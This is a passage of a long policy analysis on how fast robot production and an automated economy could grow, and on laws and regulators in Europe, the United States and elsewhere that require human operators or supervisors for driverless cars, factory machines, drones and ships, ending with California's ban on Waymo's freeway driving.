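|---|---|---|
| Robots and AI cost nothing | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
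| A robot costs $30,000, and AI needs computing hardware | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Equipment takes a month to come into use, and buildings six | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The estimate that output would double every year therefore assumes an economy that reinvests everything it makes. If people kept a share, doubling would more realistically take two or three years, compared with a few decades today. The price of robots matters little. Even if robots and computing were ten times as expensive, output would still double in about a year and a half with plants running day and night, not counting the other delays. But robots would have to last. A $30,000 robot that did $30 worth of work an hour around the clock would take six weeks to pay for itself, so it would add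 nothing if it wore out by then.

The calculation's most important assumption is full automation, and the tables provide no way to test it. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot. If Lee is right about hands or tacit knowledge, the calculation describes an economy that won't exist for a long time. Its result also doesn't independently confirm Davidson and Hadshar's, because they credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first of their two methods.

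Another weakness of the tables is that they record how much industries buy but not how hard the products are to make. In the discussion below *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader argued that advanced chips could hold everything back because their production is very complex and slow to expand. The reply was that chips need only a small share of the economy's equipment, so factories could start on more of them earlier, but that the tables might hide the problem inside a larger industry. Even with a small share of spending, chips could still limit robot production if every robot needs one and few people know how to make them.

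Binder expects any jobs that AI can't do to cause only limited trouble. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone else could move to that task, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. Moving people is easier when the task is carrying boxes than when it is repairing lithography machines, which takes years to learn. Jones and Tonetti, in a preliminary economic model, find that such "weak links" hold growth back for decades. Faster automation makes output only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060 than it would otherwise have been. Much of the difference arises because automation spreads gradually in their model, while Binder starts with AI that can do nearly everything. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how fast automation would spread, and warn that their numbers are likely to change.

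Binder's example also shows that an economy could grow rapidly without being self-sufficient. It could grow 20-fold with people doing one task in 20, but it would stop if those people died.

Even with full automation, growth would start slowly, because today's economy makes few of the machines needed. According to the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, energy output would take about four years to double, since power stations are expensive and already make up a large part of industry. The next doubling would take roughly two more years. These figures assume someone directs investment towards growth almost perfectly, which real investors would not do.

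Growth could also be faster than Binder's main estimate. Factories without people would need no offices or canteens, and cheap robot labour would make some older methods attractive again, such as steel mills with more workers and less machinery. With such changes, the third part of the series estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. Construction time then becomes the main limit, because a factory that takes six months to build can't contribute to a doubling that takes four months.

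### Eleven doublings

Morgan Stanley expects China to ship 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026, according to *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026). Production would have to grow 2,000-fold to reach 100 million a year. That is about 11 doublings (2¹¹ = 2,048), so how long it might take depends on how fast production doubles.

| Time per doubling | Time to reach 100 million a year | Approximate date |
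|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.5 years | 2032 |
| 1 year | 11 years | 2037 |
| 2 years | 22 years | 2048 |

The starting number matters much less than the doubling time. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* counts only industrial and professional use in 2025, and starting from 7,000 would add about three doublings. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) cites an industry body's much higher count, and starting from 80,000 a year would remove less than one doubling.

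Humanoid robot production doubled every six months from 2022 to 2025, according to Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026). They don't trust this rate as a guide to future growth, because production began from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. They also find that the world makes enough precision gearboxes for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, a limit that production would reach after little more than three doublings.

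But gearbox makers can expand. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Doubling yearly from 50,000 gives only 800,000 in 2030, so assuming that rate is cautious if robots become useful soon. If they don't, demand may not surge, and even doubling every two years could be too optimistic.

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to at least 100 million affordable robots, which implies doubling times no longer than those in the table. He and Cotra disagree mainly about when a good enough prototype will exist. If humanoid production doubled every year from today's level, it would reach 100 million a year only in 2037. For Cotra's forecast to hold, production would have to grow faster, or AI would have to manage with fewer humanoids and more specialised machines.

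Robots would probably become much cheaper as production grows. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd puts the current cost at about $100,000 and assumes that each doubling of production cuts it by 20%. At that rate, a robot would cost about $8,600 after 11 doublings. At 5% per doubling, the low end of the range he cites for other industries, it would still cost $57,000.

The calculation leaves out how long the robots last. Factories making 100 million robots a year could keep 500 million in service if each lasted five years, but only 50 million if each lasted six months. It also leaves out the mines, chip plants and power stations that would have to grow at the same time. At about one kilowatt each, 100 million robots would need 100 gigawatts while working, roughly the output of 100 large nuclear reactors.

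The number of robots also doesn't show how much human help they need. In February 2026, Waymo had slightly more than one agent for every 50 cars. With one person on duty for every 50 robots, 100 million robots working around the clock would need two million people on duty at any time. Covering all the shifts would take more than eight million employees, plus repair workers.

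## Laws that require a human operator

A law can require a human operator even when the machine no longer needs one. The strictest laws require someone on board or on site. Others allow a remote operator but set the operator's qualifications, location or the number of machines they may handle. A few require a company, rather than a particular person, to be responsible for the machine and able to prove it is safe.

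| What the law demands | Example | Effect on the machine | Effect on staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person on board | Czech cars at level 3 | Needs a seat, controls and a way to call the person back | At least one person per machine |
| A qualified remote person | Slovakia, Germany | Needs a data link and a safe stop in case the link fails | One person can serve several machines |
| An answerable company | Britain, Texas | Needs evidence of safety | Mostly the company's decision |

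California combines the last two, and adds people who must be able to reach a stranded vehicle.

### A driver by treaty

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which binds most European countries, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Under Article 34 bis, an amendment in force since July 2022, a vehicle meets that requirement when it uses an automated driving system that complies with technical rules and with national law on its operation. A country can therefore allow empty cars, but only after its parliament legislates.

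Czech law has allowed level 3 cars since January 2026, but Kinstellar's *Czech Republic opens the door to Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that a driver must stay in the car, ready to take control. Such a car still needs a steering wheel and pedals, and a taxi company that bought one would still have to pay a driver.

An officially approved driving system can also still require a human driver. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority gave provisional EU approval to Tesla's FSD Supervised, and Czech authorities later recognised that approval. According to e15's *Česko dalo zelenou teslám, které umějí řídit samy*, the driver must watch the road throughout and remains fully responsible, because FSD Supervised is a level 2 system.

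A Czech train is a clearer case of a legal need for an operator. In April 2025 the signalling company AŽD presented an autonomous train for a 24-kilometre line with level crossings. Felvidék.ma's *Csehországban elindult Európa első autonóm vonata* (2025) reports that the train needed no operator, but that a driver supervised it because Czech law did not permit fully autonomous railways. The evidence that it needed no operator is weak, since AŽD was still developing the system. The company wanted a law that would let someone supervise the train from a remote workstation, so its plan still required a human supervisor.

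### Thirty seconds to answer the phone

Since 1 July 2026, companies that run driverless cars in California have had to keep a dedicated telephone line for emergency services, and a remote human operator must answer within 30 seconds. Each car also needs a two-way voice link to a remote operator. When officials send an emergency geofencing message, which marks an area that vehicles must leave or avoid, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to comply. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, sets out these duties. About six months before they took effect, during a power cut in San Francisco, a dispatcher spent 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold.

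The telephone rule requires a company to staff the line whenever its cars are on the road, even if its driving software is so good that the cars never need help. At the $34 an hour assumed earlier, staffing one post around the clock costs about $298,000 a year, which is $29,800 per car for a fleet of ten but only $99 per car for a fleet of 3,000. The extra cost is lower if the same people also handle the cars' requests for help. But one person cannot guarantee an answer within 30 seconds while already on a call, so a careful company would staff more than one post.

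### Senate Bill 1246

California's next law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, goes further. From 1 July 2028, remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California for the class of vehicle, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026).

The digest applies that rule to remote drivers and mentions remote assistants in a separate rule about moving stranded vehicles. Waymo's agents in the Philippines only advise the cars, so they appear to fall outside the first rule. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph, so they probably fall within it. If courts and regulators read the law this way, companies have a reason to design cars that take advice but steer themselves, because they can then recruit staff anywhere.

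SB 1246 also requires companies to have local incident technicians who can move a vehicle by hand or tow it. Companies must dispatch a technician immediately after a crash or other incident, or when emergency services ask for one. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has until July 2028 to adopt guidelines on reasonable response times. Conklin (2026), writing on behalf of California's cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, points out that companies have no duty to send anyone to the scene until the law takes effect.

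Those guidelines may affect staffing more than anything else in the law. Under an earlier version, first responders would have a contact on site within ten minutes. At an assumed 15 mph, a technician can drive 2.5 miles in that time. On a regular street grid, the area within that distance of a post is a diamond of 2 × 2.5² = 12.5 square miles. To cover San Francisco's area of about 47 square miles, each company would need at least four posts, which would take 17 full-time employees to staff around the clock. With 30 minutes allowed, one central post could cover the whole city, although a second incident at the same time would have to wait.

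Under other provisions, a commercial vehicle with no manual controls must be built so that remote staff can put it in neutral for an emergency worker to push, move it as the worker directs, or switch it off. Companies also need enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that may run at once. That capacity helps in a surge only if enough agents are on duty to use it, and the digest sets no minimum number of agents.

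A city can sue for up to $10,000 per vehicle when a vehicle blocks emergency work for more than 30 minutes. On the night of the power cut, a stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. If a technician post costs as much as a remote one, it would have to prevent about 30 maximum penalties a year to pay for itself, so the duty to dispatch someone matters more than the penalty.

Companies will have to give the DMV quarterly records of immobilised vehicles, obstructions, crashes and technicians' response times, and the department will publish summaries. The digest does not mention how many requests cars send to remote agents, so the intervention rates that seven companies refused to give Senator Markey could stay private.

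### The ratio that California dropped

SB 1246 began as a stricter bill. The March 2026 version limited each remote worker to three vehicles and covered assistants as well as drivers, according to a Senate committee's analysis, *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (California Legislature, 2026). The bill's sponsor, Senator Dave Cortese, wanted to end "the practice of one person monitoring dozens of vehicles with no accountability", according to his office's *No Driver, No Oversight?*. The digest of the final law includes no limit on the number of vehicles per worker.

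If a law had required one worker for every three vehicles in Waymo's entire fleet in February 2026, the company would have needed 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. At $34 an hour, the annual cost would have risen from $21 million to $298 million, or from about $1 a ride to $14. Better software would not reduce this cost, because the required ratio would stay the same however rarely the cars needed help.

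Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objects that such ratios are arbitrary and that the bill treated driving and advising as the same job. The foundation, a think tank that favours light regulation, prefers performance rules. One such rule would limit how long a stopped car may wait for help, which would reward companies whose cars rarely stop. A fixed ratio is easier to check, because an inspector can compare it with a staff roster, while a limit on waiting times needs reliable logs and someone able to audit them.

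Cortese said he wanted the final bill to ensure that "a human being is there to respond, immediately" when something goes wrong (Senator Dave Cortese's office's *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*). An emergency line and local technicians serve that aim better than a quota of remote operators in another state.

### Slovak drivers and German engineers

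Slovakia has allowed fully automated vehicles since 1 December 2026, provided that a person supervises them from a control centre in the country. The news site Refresher summarises the rules as the transport analyst Jozef Drahovský described them to Slovak journalists. The supervisor must be over 18, have at least three years' driving experience and be trained by the manufacturer. One supervisor may watch several vehicles but may drive only one at a time.

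This limit matters most in a small control centre. If one supervisor watches ten vehicles and spends five minutes driving one of them around a blocked junction, the other nine are unsupervised unless a colleague takes over. TASR's *Podmienky pre používanie automatizovaných vozidiel sú v 2. čítaní* reported in June 2026 that the government's bill required continuous monitoring from the control centre and the ability to bring a vehicle to a safe state at once. If the final text kept that duty, an operator would need spare supervisors even when remote driving is rare.

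The company also needs a licence from the transport ministry, and its vehicles may use only approved roads. An onboard recorder must save the 30 seconds before a safety incident and the ten seconds after it. The bill set fines of €5,000 to €50,000 for the licence holder, which can be a company, and €1,000 to €5,000 for the supervisor. Drahovský's conclusion that legal responsibility always stays with a human, because AI has no legal personality, is therefore too simple. When he wrote, no vehicle had obtained permission.

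Slovakia's government had said its goal was road safety at least comparable to that of human drivers, according to Info.sk's *Slovensko sa pripravuje na autá bez vodiča. Ministerstvo dopravy už chystá legislatívu*. A supervisor's three years of driving experience doesn't show that the vehicle meets this goal, and is more useful when the supervisor is driving.

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, defines a "technical supervisor" as a natural person who can deactivate a vehicle and approve manoeuvres. If the car cannot continue by itself, it must propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough information to judge it. The supervisor approves or refuses the manoeuvre, but the car does the driving. When a car enters a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers and take any steps that traffic safety requires.

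The German supervisor's job resembles that of a Waymo agent, and the Act does not set a number of vehicles per supervisor. But the required qualifications are very different from Slovakia's. The 2022 implementing ordinance required a degree in a field such as mechanical or electrical engineering, or a state-certified technician's qualification. An engineer may understand a fault message better than an experienced motorist does, but it is less clear why someone should need a degree to judge a path around a parked van. The requirement makes each supervisor more expensive, which gives companies more reason to have each one oversee many cars.

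German law also requires a car to put itself into a minimal risk condition if it loses its radio link to the human operator, even if its software could have finished the trip. A network failure could therefore stop a whole fleet, so the mobile network becomes part of the operational design domain.

### Britain and Texas: someone to hold responsible

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives. The Act also requires safety principles that aim for a standard equal to or higher than that of careful and competent human drivers. UKTN's *AV Bill becomes law as government teases 2026 for self-driving cars* (2024) notes that the person in the car is not responsible for accidents while the car is driving itself.

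Under the Act, some journeys have a "user-in-charge", who sits in the vehicle and must take over when prompted by the vehicle. On journeys without one, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems. The Act does not set a staffing ratio for the operator or require its employees to have a degree. It leaves details to regulations and licences, which could still impose a staffing requirement. The government planned to have these in place in the second half of 2027.

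Texas went further in 2017. Its Transportation Code treats the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law, whether or not the owner is in the vehicle, so the legal operator can be a company. A hearing paper from California's Assembly Transportation Committee describes new DMV regulations that similarly let police issue notices of noncompliance for traffic violations by driverless cars.

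International rules may follow the same approach. *A Global Legal Framework for Fully Autonomous Vehicles*, by Mičák and Lukashenko, describes a draft United Nations regulation that an expert group adopted in January 2026 and sent to its parent body for a vote in June. Under the draft, a manufacturer has to present a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) and keep monitoring its vehicles in service. The regulation could make it easier to sell the same car in several countries, but each country could still require its own kind of supervisor.

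### Mobile machines in European factories

Factory machines fall under different laws. In the European Union, Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. It introduces rules for autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless forklifts. The definition covers machines whose essential safety functions work in their operating area "without permanent interaction of an operator".

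Such a machine must, where relevant, have a supervisory function that lets a remote supervisor receive information and alerts, stop or start the machine, and move it to a safe position. The manufacturer must design the function so that the supervisor can do these things only while they can see the area, directly or through cameras, and the protective devices are working. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

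To meet the last requirement, the function must be active, but nobody has to watch all the time, because the regulation defines supervision as "permanent or non-permanent". A driverless forklift could therefore move pallets through a dark warehouse at night while someone elsewhere waits for alerts. To restart it remotely after a fault, that person needs a view of the aisle, so the factory may have to install cameras and lights that the forklift doesn't use. These provisions don't limit the number of machines per supervisor.

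The mobile-machinery rules rely mainly on physical protection. An autonomous machine must operate in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, detect people and obstacles near it, or both. These rules do not cover a fixed robot in a welding cell, but a separate requirement applies to any machine whose control system changes its own behaviour by learning. The manufacturer must prevent such a machine from acting beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

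### Article 14 of the AI Act

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is in the EU's AI Act. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely with a stop button or similar control. Providers must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

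Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, context and autonomy, but it does not specify how many people must oversee the system or where they must be. A trained person on call may be enough for a slow transport robot, while the provider of a machine that can injure someone within a second would have to rely mainly on automatic protection.

Many machines under AI control fall outside the article. As adopted in 2024, the Act counted AI in a product as high-risk when two conditions held: the AI was a safety component or was itself the product, and EU product law required an outside body to assess that product. The following cases show how narrow this can be:

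- A robot arm uses a learned policy to pick up parts inside a fence, and a conventional interlock stops it when someone opens the gate. The policy is probably not high-risk, because the interlock provides the safety function and the robot needs no outside assessment for its AI.
- A mobile robot uses machine learning to decide whether a person is in its path and whether to brake. The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment of self-evolving safety functions of this type, so under the 2024 text Article 14 could apply.
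- A robotaxi depends on AI for almost everything, but the Act leaves vehicles, aircraft and ships largely to their own product laws. Article 14 does not apply to it directly.

The Act separately lists uses that are high-risk in themselves, including safety components in the operation of road traffic and electricity supply. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Machine builders had lobbied for the Machinery Regulation alone to govern their products, so a manufacturer has to check the amended list of product laws before assuming that Article 14 directly covers a factory robot.

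### Robot standards and American factories

Most industrial robots also follow ISO 10218, an international safety standard revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the gripper, guards and work area. The standard requires a risk assessment, an emergency stop, and protection against unauthorised software changes that could affect safety. While a worker programs the robot from inside its reach, it must stop if the worker releases a special switch. The standard doesn't require anyone to watch the robot during automatic operation.

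Instead, engineers have to keep people away from dangerous movement or make contact harmless. One method, speed and separation monitoring, slows or stops the robot as a person approaches. Let *t*ᵣ be the time the system takes to react, *t*ₛ the time the robot then takes to stop, *v* the robot's speed and *b* its braking distance. If a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres a second, the distance at which it must start to react is at least

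1.6(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *vt*ᵣ + *b*,

plus allowances for sensor error and for an outstretched arm. In an invented case, a robot moving at 1 metre a second reacts in 0.1 seconds and needs 0.3 seconds and 15 centimetres to stop. The distance is 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.89 metres before the allowances. No human supervisor could reliably press a button in a tenth of a second, so the standard's answer to a close approach has to be a machine.

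An ordinary emergency stop makes a fixed robot arm safe by cutting its power, but a two-legged humanoid without power falls over and could land on the person who pressed the button. The draft standard ISO 25785-1 covers industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance. Its central problem is how such a robot can stop and fall without hurting anyone. Until the committee finishes it, manufacturers can use the draft as guidance but cannot claim to meet a published standard. Meanwhile, companies often keep humanoids in areas that people don't enter, which makes the robots less useful for working alongside people.

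ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In the United States, a factory generally needs no government approval before turning on a robot. The workplace-safety agency OSHA has no standard specifically for industrial robots. It applies general rules on machine guarding and lockout, along with the employer's duty to prevent recognised serious hazards, and usually enforces them through inspections and penalties. Electrical equipment may need certification by a recognised laboratory, but this isn't a licence to run without an operator. A factory owner breaks no general rule by sending workers home and running the robots overnight, so American law is a weak explanation for why people still work in robot cells.

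### Drones and ships

Aviation rules come closer than factory rules to requiring an operator for each machine. Under Part 107 of the American drone regulations, a remote pilot may fly only one drone at a time and must keep it in sight, unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) waives these limits. Under these limits, a delivery company cannot save much labour, however well its drones fly.

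In August 2025 the FAA proposed a new Part 108 for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The proposal would move responsibility from individual pilots to organisations. Software could fly the drones, but each company would have to name an operations supervisor, responsible for the whole operation, and flight coordinators, who monitor flights and can intervene. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. A smaller delivery company could fly up to 100 active drones under a permit, and a larger one would need a certificate and stricter safety management.

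The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has drafted a code for "maritime autonomous surface ships". Under the timetable it agreed in June 2025, member states were to adopt a voluntary version in May 2026 and a mandatory one by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032. Existing conventions assume a crew. The collision regulations, for example, require a proper lookout "by sight and hearing", and the country where a ship is registered decides how many people it must carry.

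The IMO's negotiators agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master, whatever its level of automation. The master need not be on board but must have the means to intervene. Responsibility may pass from one master to another during a voyage, as long as exactly one person holds it at any time. A ship could therefore cross an ocean with no one on board, while masters in an office hand over responsibility at the end of each shift.

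## Whether regulators' capacity limits deployment

Laws like these have an effect only if an authority has the means to apply them. An authority's regulatory capacity is the staff, expertise, data, test methods and legal powers it has for approving and policing machines. Companies often blame slow regulators for the small number of driverless machines in use, while critics complain that the same regulators are too lenient. Both can be right, because the effect of a weak authority depends on when the law requires it to act.

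| Legal system | What happens when the authority lacks capacity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Machines wait, including safe ones | US exemptions for cars without a steering wheel |
| Self-certification | Machines enter service on time, faults included | Ordinary American cars, most factory robots |
| Permit with later enforcement | Faults come to light late, and the authority may then halt the machines suddenly | Robotaxis in California |

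One vehicle can be subject to three kinds of regulation. For a San Francisco robotaxi, the manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets federal standards, the state's DMV issues a permit it can later restrict, and a second state agency approves the plan for keeping passengers safe.

### Waiting for approval

An applicant's wait depends on the number of examiners and how much work each application takes. If an authority has six examiners and each application takes one examiner nine months, it can decide 6 × 12/9 = 8 applications a year. If ten arrive each year, the backlog grows by two a year, and after four years a new applicant waits a year before review starts. An agreed safety test could help more than hiring would. If it cut the work to three months per application, the same six examiners could decide 24 a year. Without such a test, each applicant has to devise its own way of proving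 safety, and the examiners have to judge the method as well as the result.

The clearest American case is cars without a steering wheel or pedals. Federal safety standards were written for cars with these controls, so a manufacturer that leaves them out may need a temporary exemption. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can let it sell up to 2,500 such vehicles a year if they are as safe as compliant ones and the exemption is in the public interest. According to NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*, an exemption covers two or three years of production, so one exemption allows at most 7,500 vehicles.

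The American cap of 2,500 vehicles a year is enough for a trial but not for mass production. Asianet Newsable, citing Reuters, reports that Tesla wants to build a million of its Cybercab robotaxis in Germany, 400 times that cap. Congress set the cap by statute, so NHTSA could not raise it by hiring more examiners.

Examiners do affect how long an exemption decision takes. NHTSA has to publish notice of an application, invite public comments and publish its decision. The delivery-robot company Nuro applied in October 2018 and received its exemption about 16 months later, in February 2020, for a small, slow vehicle that carried no people. CarScoops reports that General Motors applied on 17 February 2022 for exemption from six standards, for a car that appears to be the Cruise Origin. GM shelved the Origin in July 2024, 29 months later, without having received a decision.

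General Motors gave regulatory uncertainty as one reason for shelving the Origin, but by then its subsidiary Cruise had lost its California permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The accident may explain why the company gave up, but not the first 20 months of waiting. That delay probably had more to do with NHTSA's process than with its number of staff. The law firm Baker Donelson writes that NHTSA itself has acknowledged that the process, which it designed for conventional vehicles, is poorly suited to timely decisions on automated ones.

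In June 2025 the US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, agreed with critics' complaints about waiting years for exemptions. Transport Topics quotes NHTSA's chief counsel as expecting most decisions "within months rather than years". NHTSA also planned a rule that would let it exempt vehicles built before it granted the exemption. A company could then build cars while it waited, which would make a delay less expensive, but if NHTSA refused, the company would be left with cars it could not sell.

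The Cybercab's launch is weak evidence about whether exemptions now come faster, because it is unclear whether Tesla received one. The car has no steering wheel or pedals. In November 2026 Tesla extended its public rides from Austin to Dallas and invited a few customers near Austin to reserve a car for $29,990. Asianet Newsable's account of the launch mentions no exemption. Tesla could have received one, or it could have certified that the car meets the standards as written, in which case the cap would not apply. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox once certified its own car, which also lacks manual controls, and NHTSA spent years investigating whether it was entitled to do so. In August 2025 the agency granted Zoox an exemption for demonstrations and closed the case.

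The exemption process has also limited the deployment of driverless cars less than its critics suggest. Waymo did not have to wait for an exemption, because its cars kept their steering wheels and pedals. The wait delayed cheaper or roomier robotaxis built without them, but not driverless taxis in general.

Waymo has still had to wait for other approvals. In November 2025, the DMV approved a larger service area in California, including San Diego and Sacramento, and a new vehicle called the Ojai. Waymo then asked the state's Public Utilities Commission, in *Advice Letter 0004*, to approve an updated passenger safety plan. The commission approved it effective 14 August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV's decision (CPUC, 2026). Waymo's plan dates from January, so the company used some of that time itself, and the commission may have spent the rest weighing real concerns. A staff shortage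 could therefore have delayed Waymo by at most nine months here.

In the EU, the shortage would be of notified bodies, the organisations that governments authorise to make outside assessments. The Machinery Regulation will require such an assessment for safety functions that change through learning. Experience with presses and saws does not qualify an assessor to judge a neural network, so some authorised bodies may be unable to do this work.

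Medical devices show what such a shortage can do. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications under the EU's new device rules, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. The EU then moved the deadline for existing devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. The shortage delayed the new rules more than the devices, many of which stayed on sale with old certificates. A new kind of robot would have to wait because it has no old certificate. But few robots need assessment by a notified body, because a manufacturer can leave the safety function to a conventional interlock.

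### When manufacturers certify themselves

American car makers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA writes the standards, tests some cars and investigates defects, but it does not approve a model before it goes on sale. Understaffing at NHTSA therefore does not delay ordinary cars, but it does lead to more incidents before somebody corrects a fault. A fault that causes *r* incidents per mile in a fleet that drives *m* miles a week will cause *rmt* incidents if it takes *t* weeks to correct.

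If a fleet drives four million miles a week, as Waymo's did in February 2026, and a hypothetical fault causes one incident every two million miles, 80 incidents will occur during a 40-week investigation. If the fleet doubles, 160 will occur, even though the fault rate is the same. An agency whose staff doesn't grow therefore falls further behind as the fleets it oversees grow.

Waymo's cars continued to have trouble with school buses after the company tried to correct the fault. The car in Austin passed its bus in January 2026, a month after Waymo's recall over the same problem. Such a recall formally declares a safety defect, which Waymo corrects with a software update. In November 2026, ten months after the Austin incident, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*,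 most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. The cars carried passengers throughout those ten months. NHTSA may have been gathering evidence before it opened the query, so the date is an imperfect measure of how slow it was.

NHTSA can open an investigation quickly, as it did with the Cybercab a day after the launch in Austin (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). Finishing an investigation takes more staff than opening one. In 2023 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that NHTSA's defect investigators were missing their own deadlines. Two years later, Reuters reported that the agency was losing more than a quarter of its roughly 770 employees under the government's programme of staff cuts. That total does not show how many people work on automated vehicles, but the agency's defect investigators were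 already missing deadlines before the cuts.

In July 2026 NHTSA wrote a letter about driverless vehicles that block first responders, and in September it published a strategy called "AV 5.0". Someone still has to collect reports of blocked ambulances and check whether the companies have fixed the problem, because neither document takes faulty cars off the road.

Markey (2026) wants NHTSA to take on more of this work. In his letter to its administrator, he accepts that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and may be a useful backup, but he calls the industry opaque. Part of the capacity he wants is data on intervention rates, which the companies refused to give him.

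### California's freeway ban

California issues permits for driverless cars and can restrict them later. In November 2026 it used that power to bar Waymo from its freeways, after the same kind of mistake had recurred over seven months.

In April, Waymo's cars in Phoenix, Arizona, drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times, five of them on one day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken steps to help the cars recognise closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing off a lane and into an active construction site. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

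Waymo stopped freeway driving again the next day and recalled 3,871 cars in June to update their software. The new software was better at recognising construction zones and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote agents more ways to help a car that had entered one. It began installing the update on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. American recall law does not require NHTSA to test a remedy before the cars go back into service.

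*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the mistakes happened again in the autumn, with eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo changed its operating limits to keep its cars away from freeway closures, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Three days later, three of its cars drove into an active work site on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, according to Rivers, a Waymo tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder until the police blocked that too.

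On 11 November, the DMV prohibited Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the DMV's finding that the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV announced the order on 17 November, and Waymo suspended freeway driving in the rest of the country as well. It had offered freeway trips in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars kept working on city streets, but on freeways it returned to human operators, continuing tests with specialists behind the wheel.

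Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, which together appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars:

- **Closed freeway lanes:** A car may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events. It had no final remedy when Rivers wrote on 30 November, so keeping the cars off freeways served as the temporary one.
- **Officers directing traffic:** A car may fail to stay stopped when an officer directs traffic by hand. Waymo traced this to a collision in which its car had followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. It had finished updating the cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

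The freeway ban has no end date. Waymo has to give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and the DMV will then decide whether to allow the cars back on freeways.

The DMV acted only two days after the Burlingame incident, but at least 24 Waymo cars had already entered closed lanes or construction zones since April. The best chance to prevent the later incidents came in June, when someone could have independently checked whether the new software worked.

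Even a good check in June might have missed the problem. The eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November averaged one every 4.6 days. At that rate, about 21 would have happened in the 98 days between Waymo's return to the freeways and 1 October, and the chance of having none would be less than one in a billion. Waymo's recall counts incidents only from 1 October. If there really were none before then, something must have changed in the autumn, such as the software, the amount of roadwork or the number of freeway trips, and a check in June could not have detected the fault. To catch such faults, an authority would have to repeat its test after major updates and watch incident reports in between, which takes far more capacity than issuing one permit.

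A more capable regulator might have either reduced or increased driverless driving. It might have found the remaining fault in June and kept the cars off the freeways all summer, depriving Californians of 139 days of service. Or it might have helped Waymo find a better remedy sooner and so avoid the ban. The incidents caused no reported injuries, so the delay in stopping them did little harm, though construction workers faced a risk they had not agreed to.

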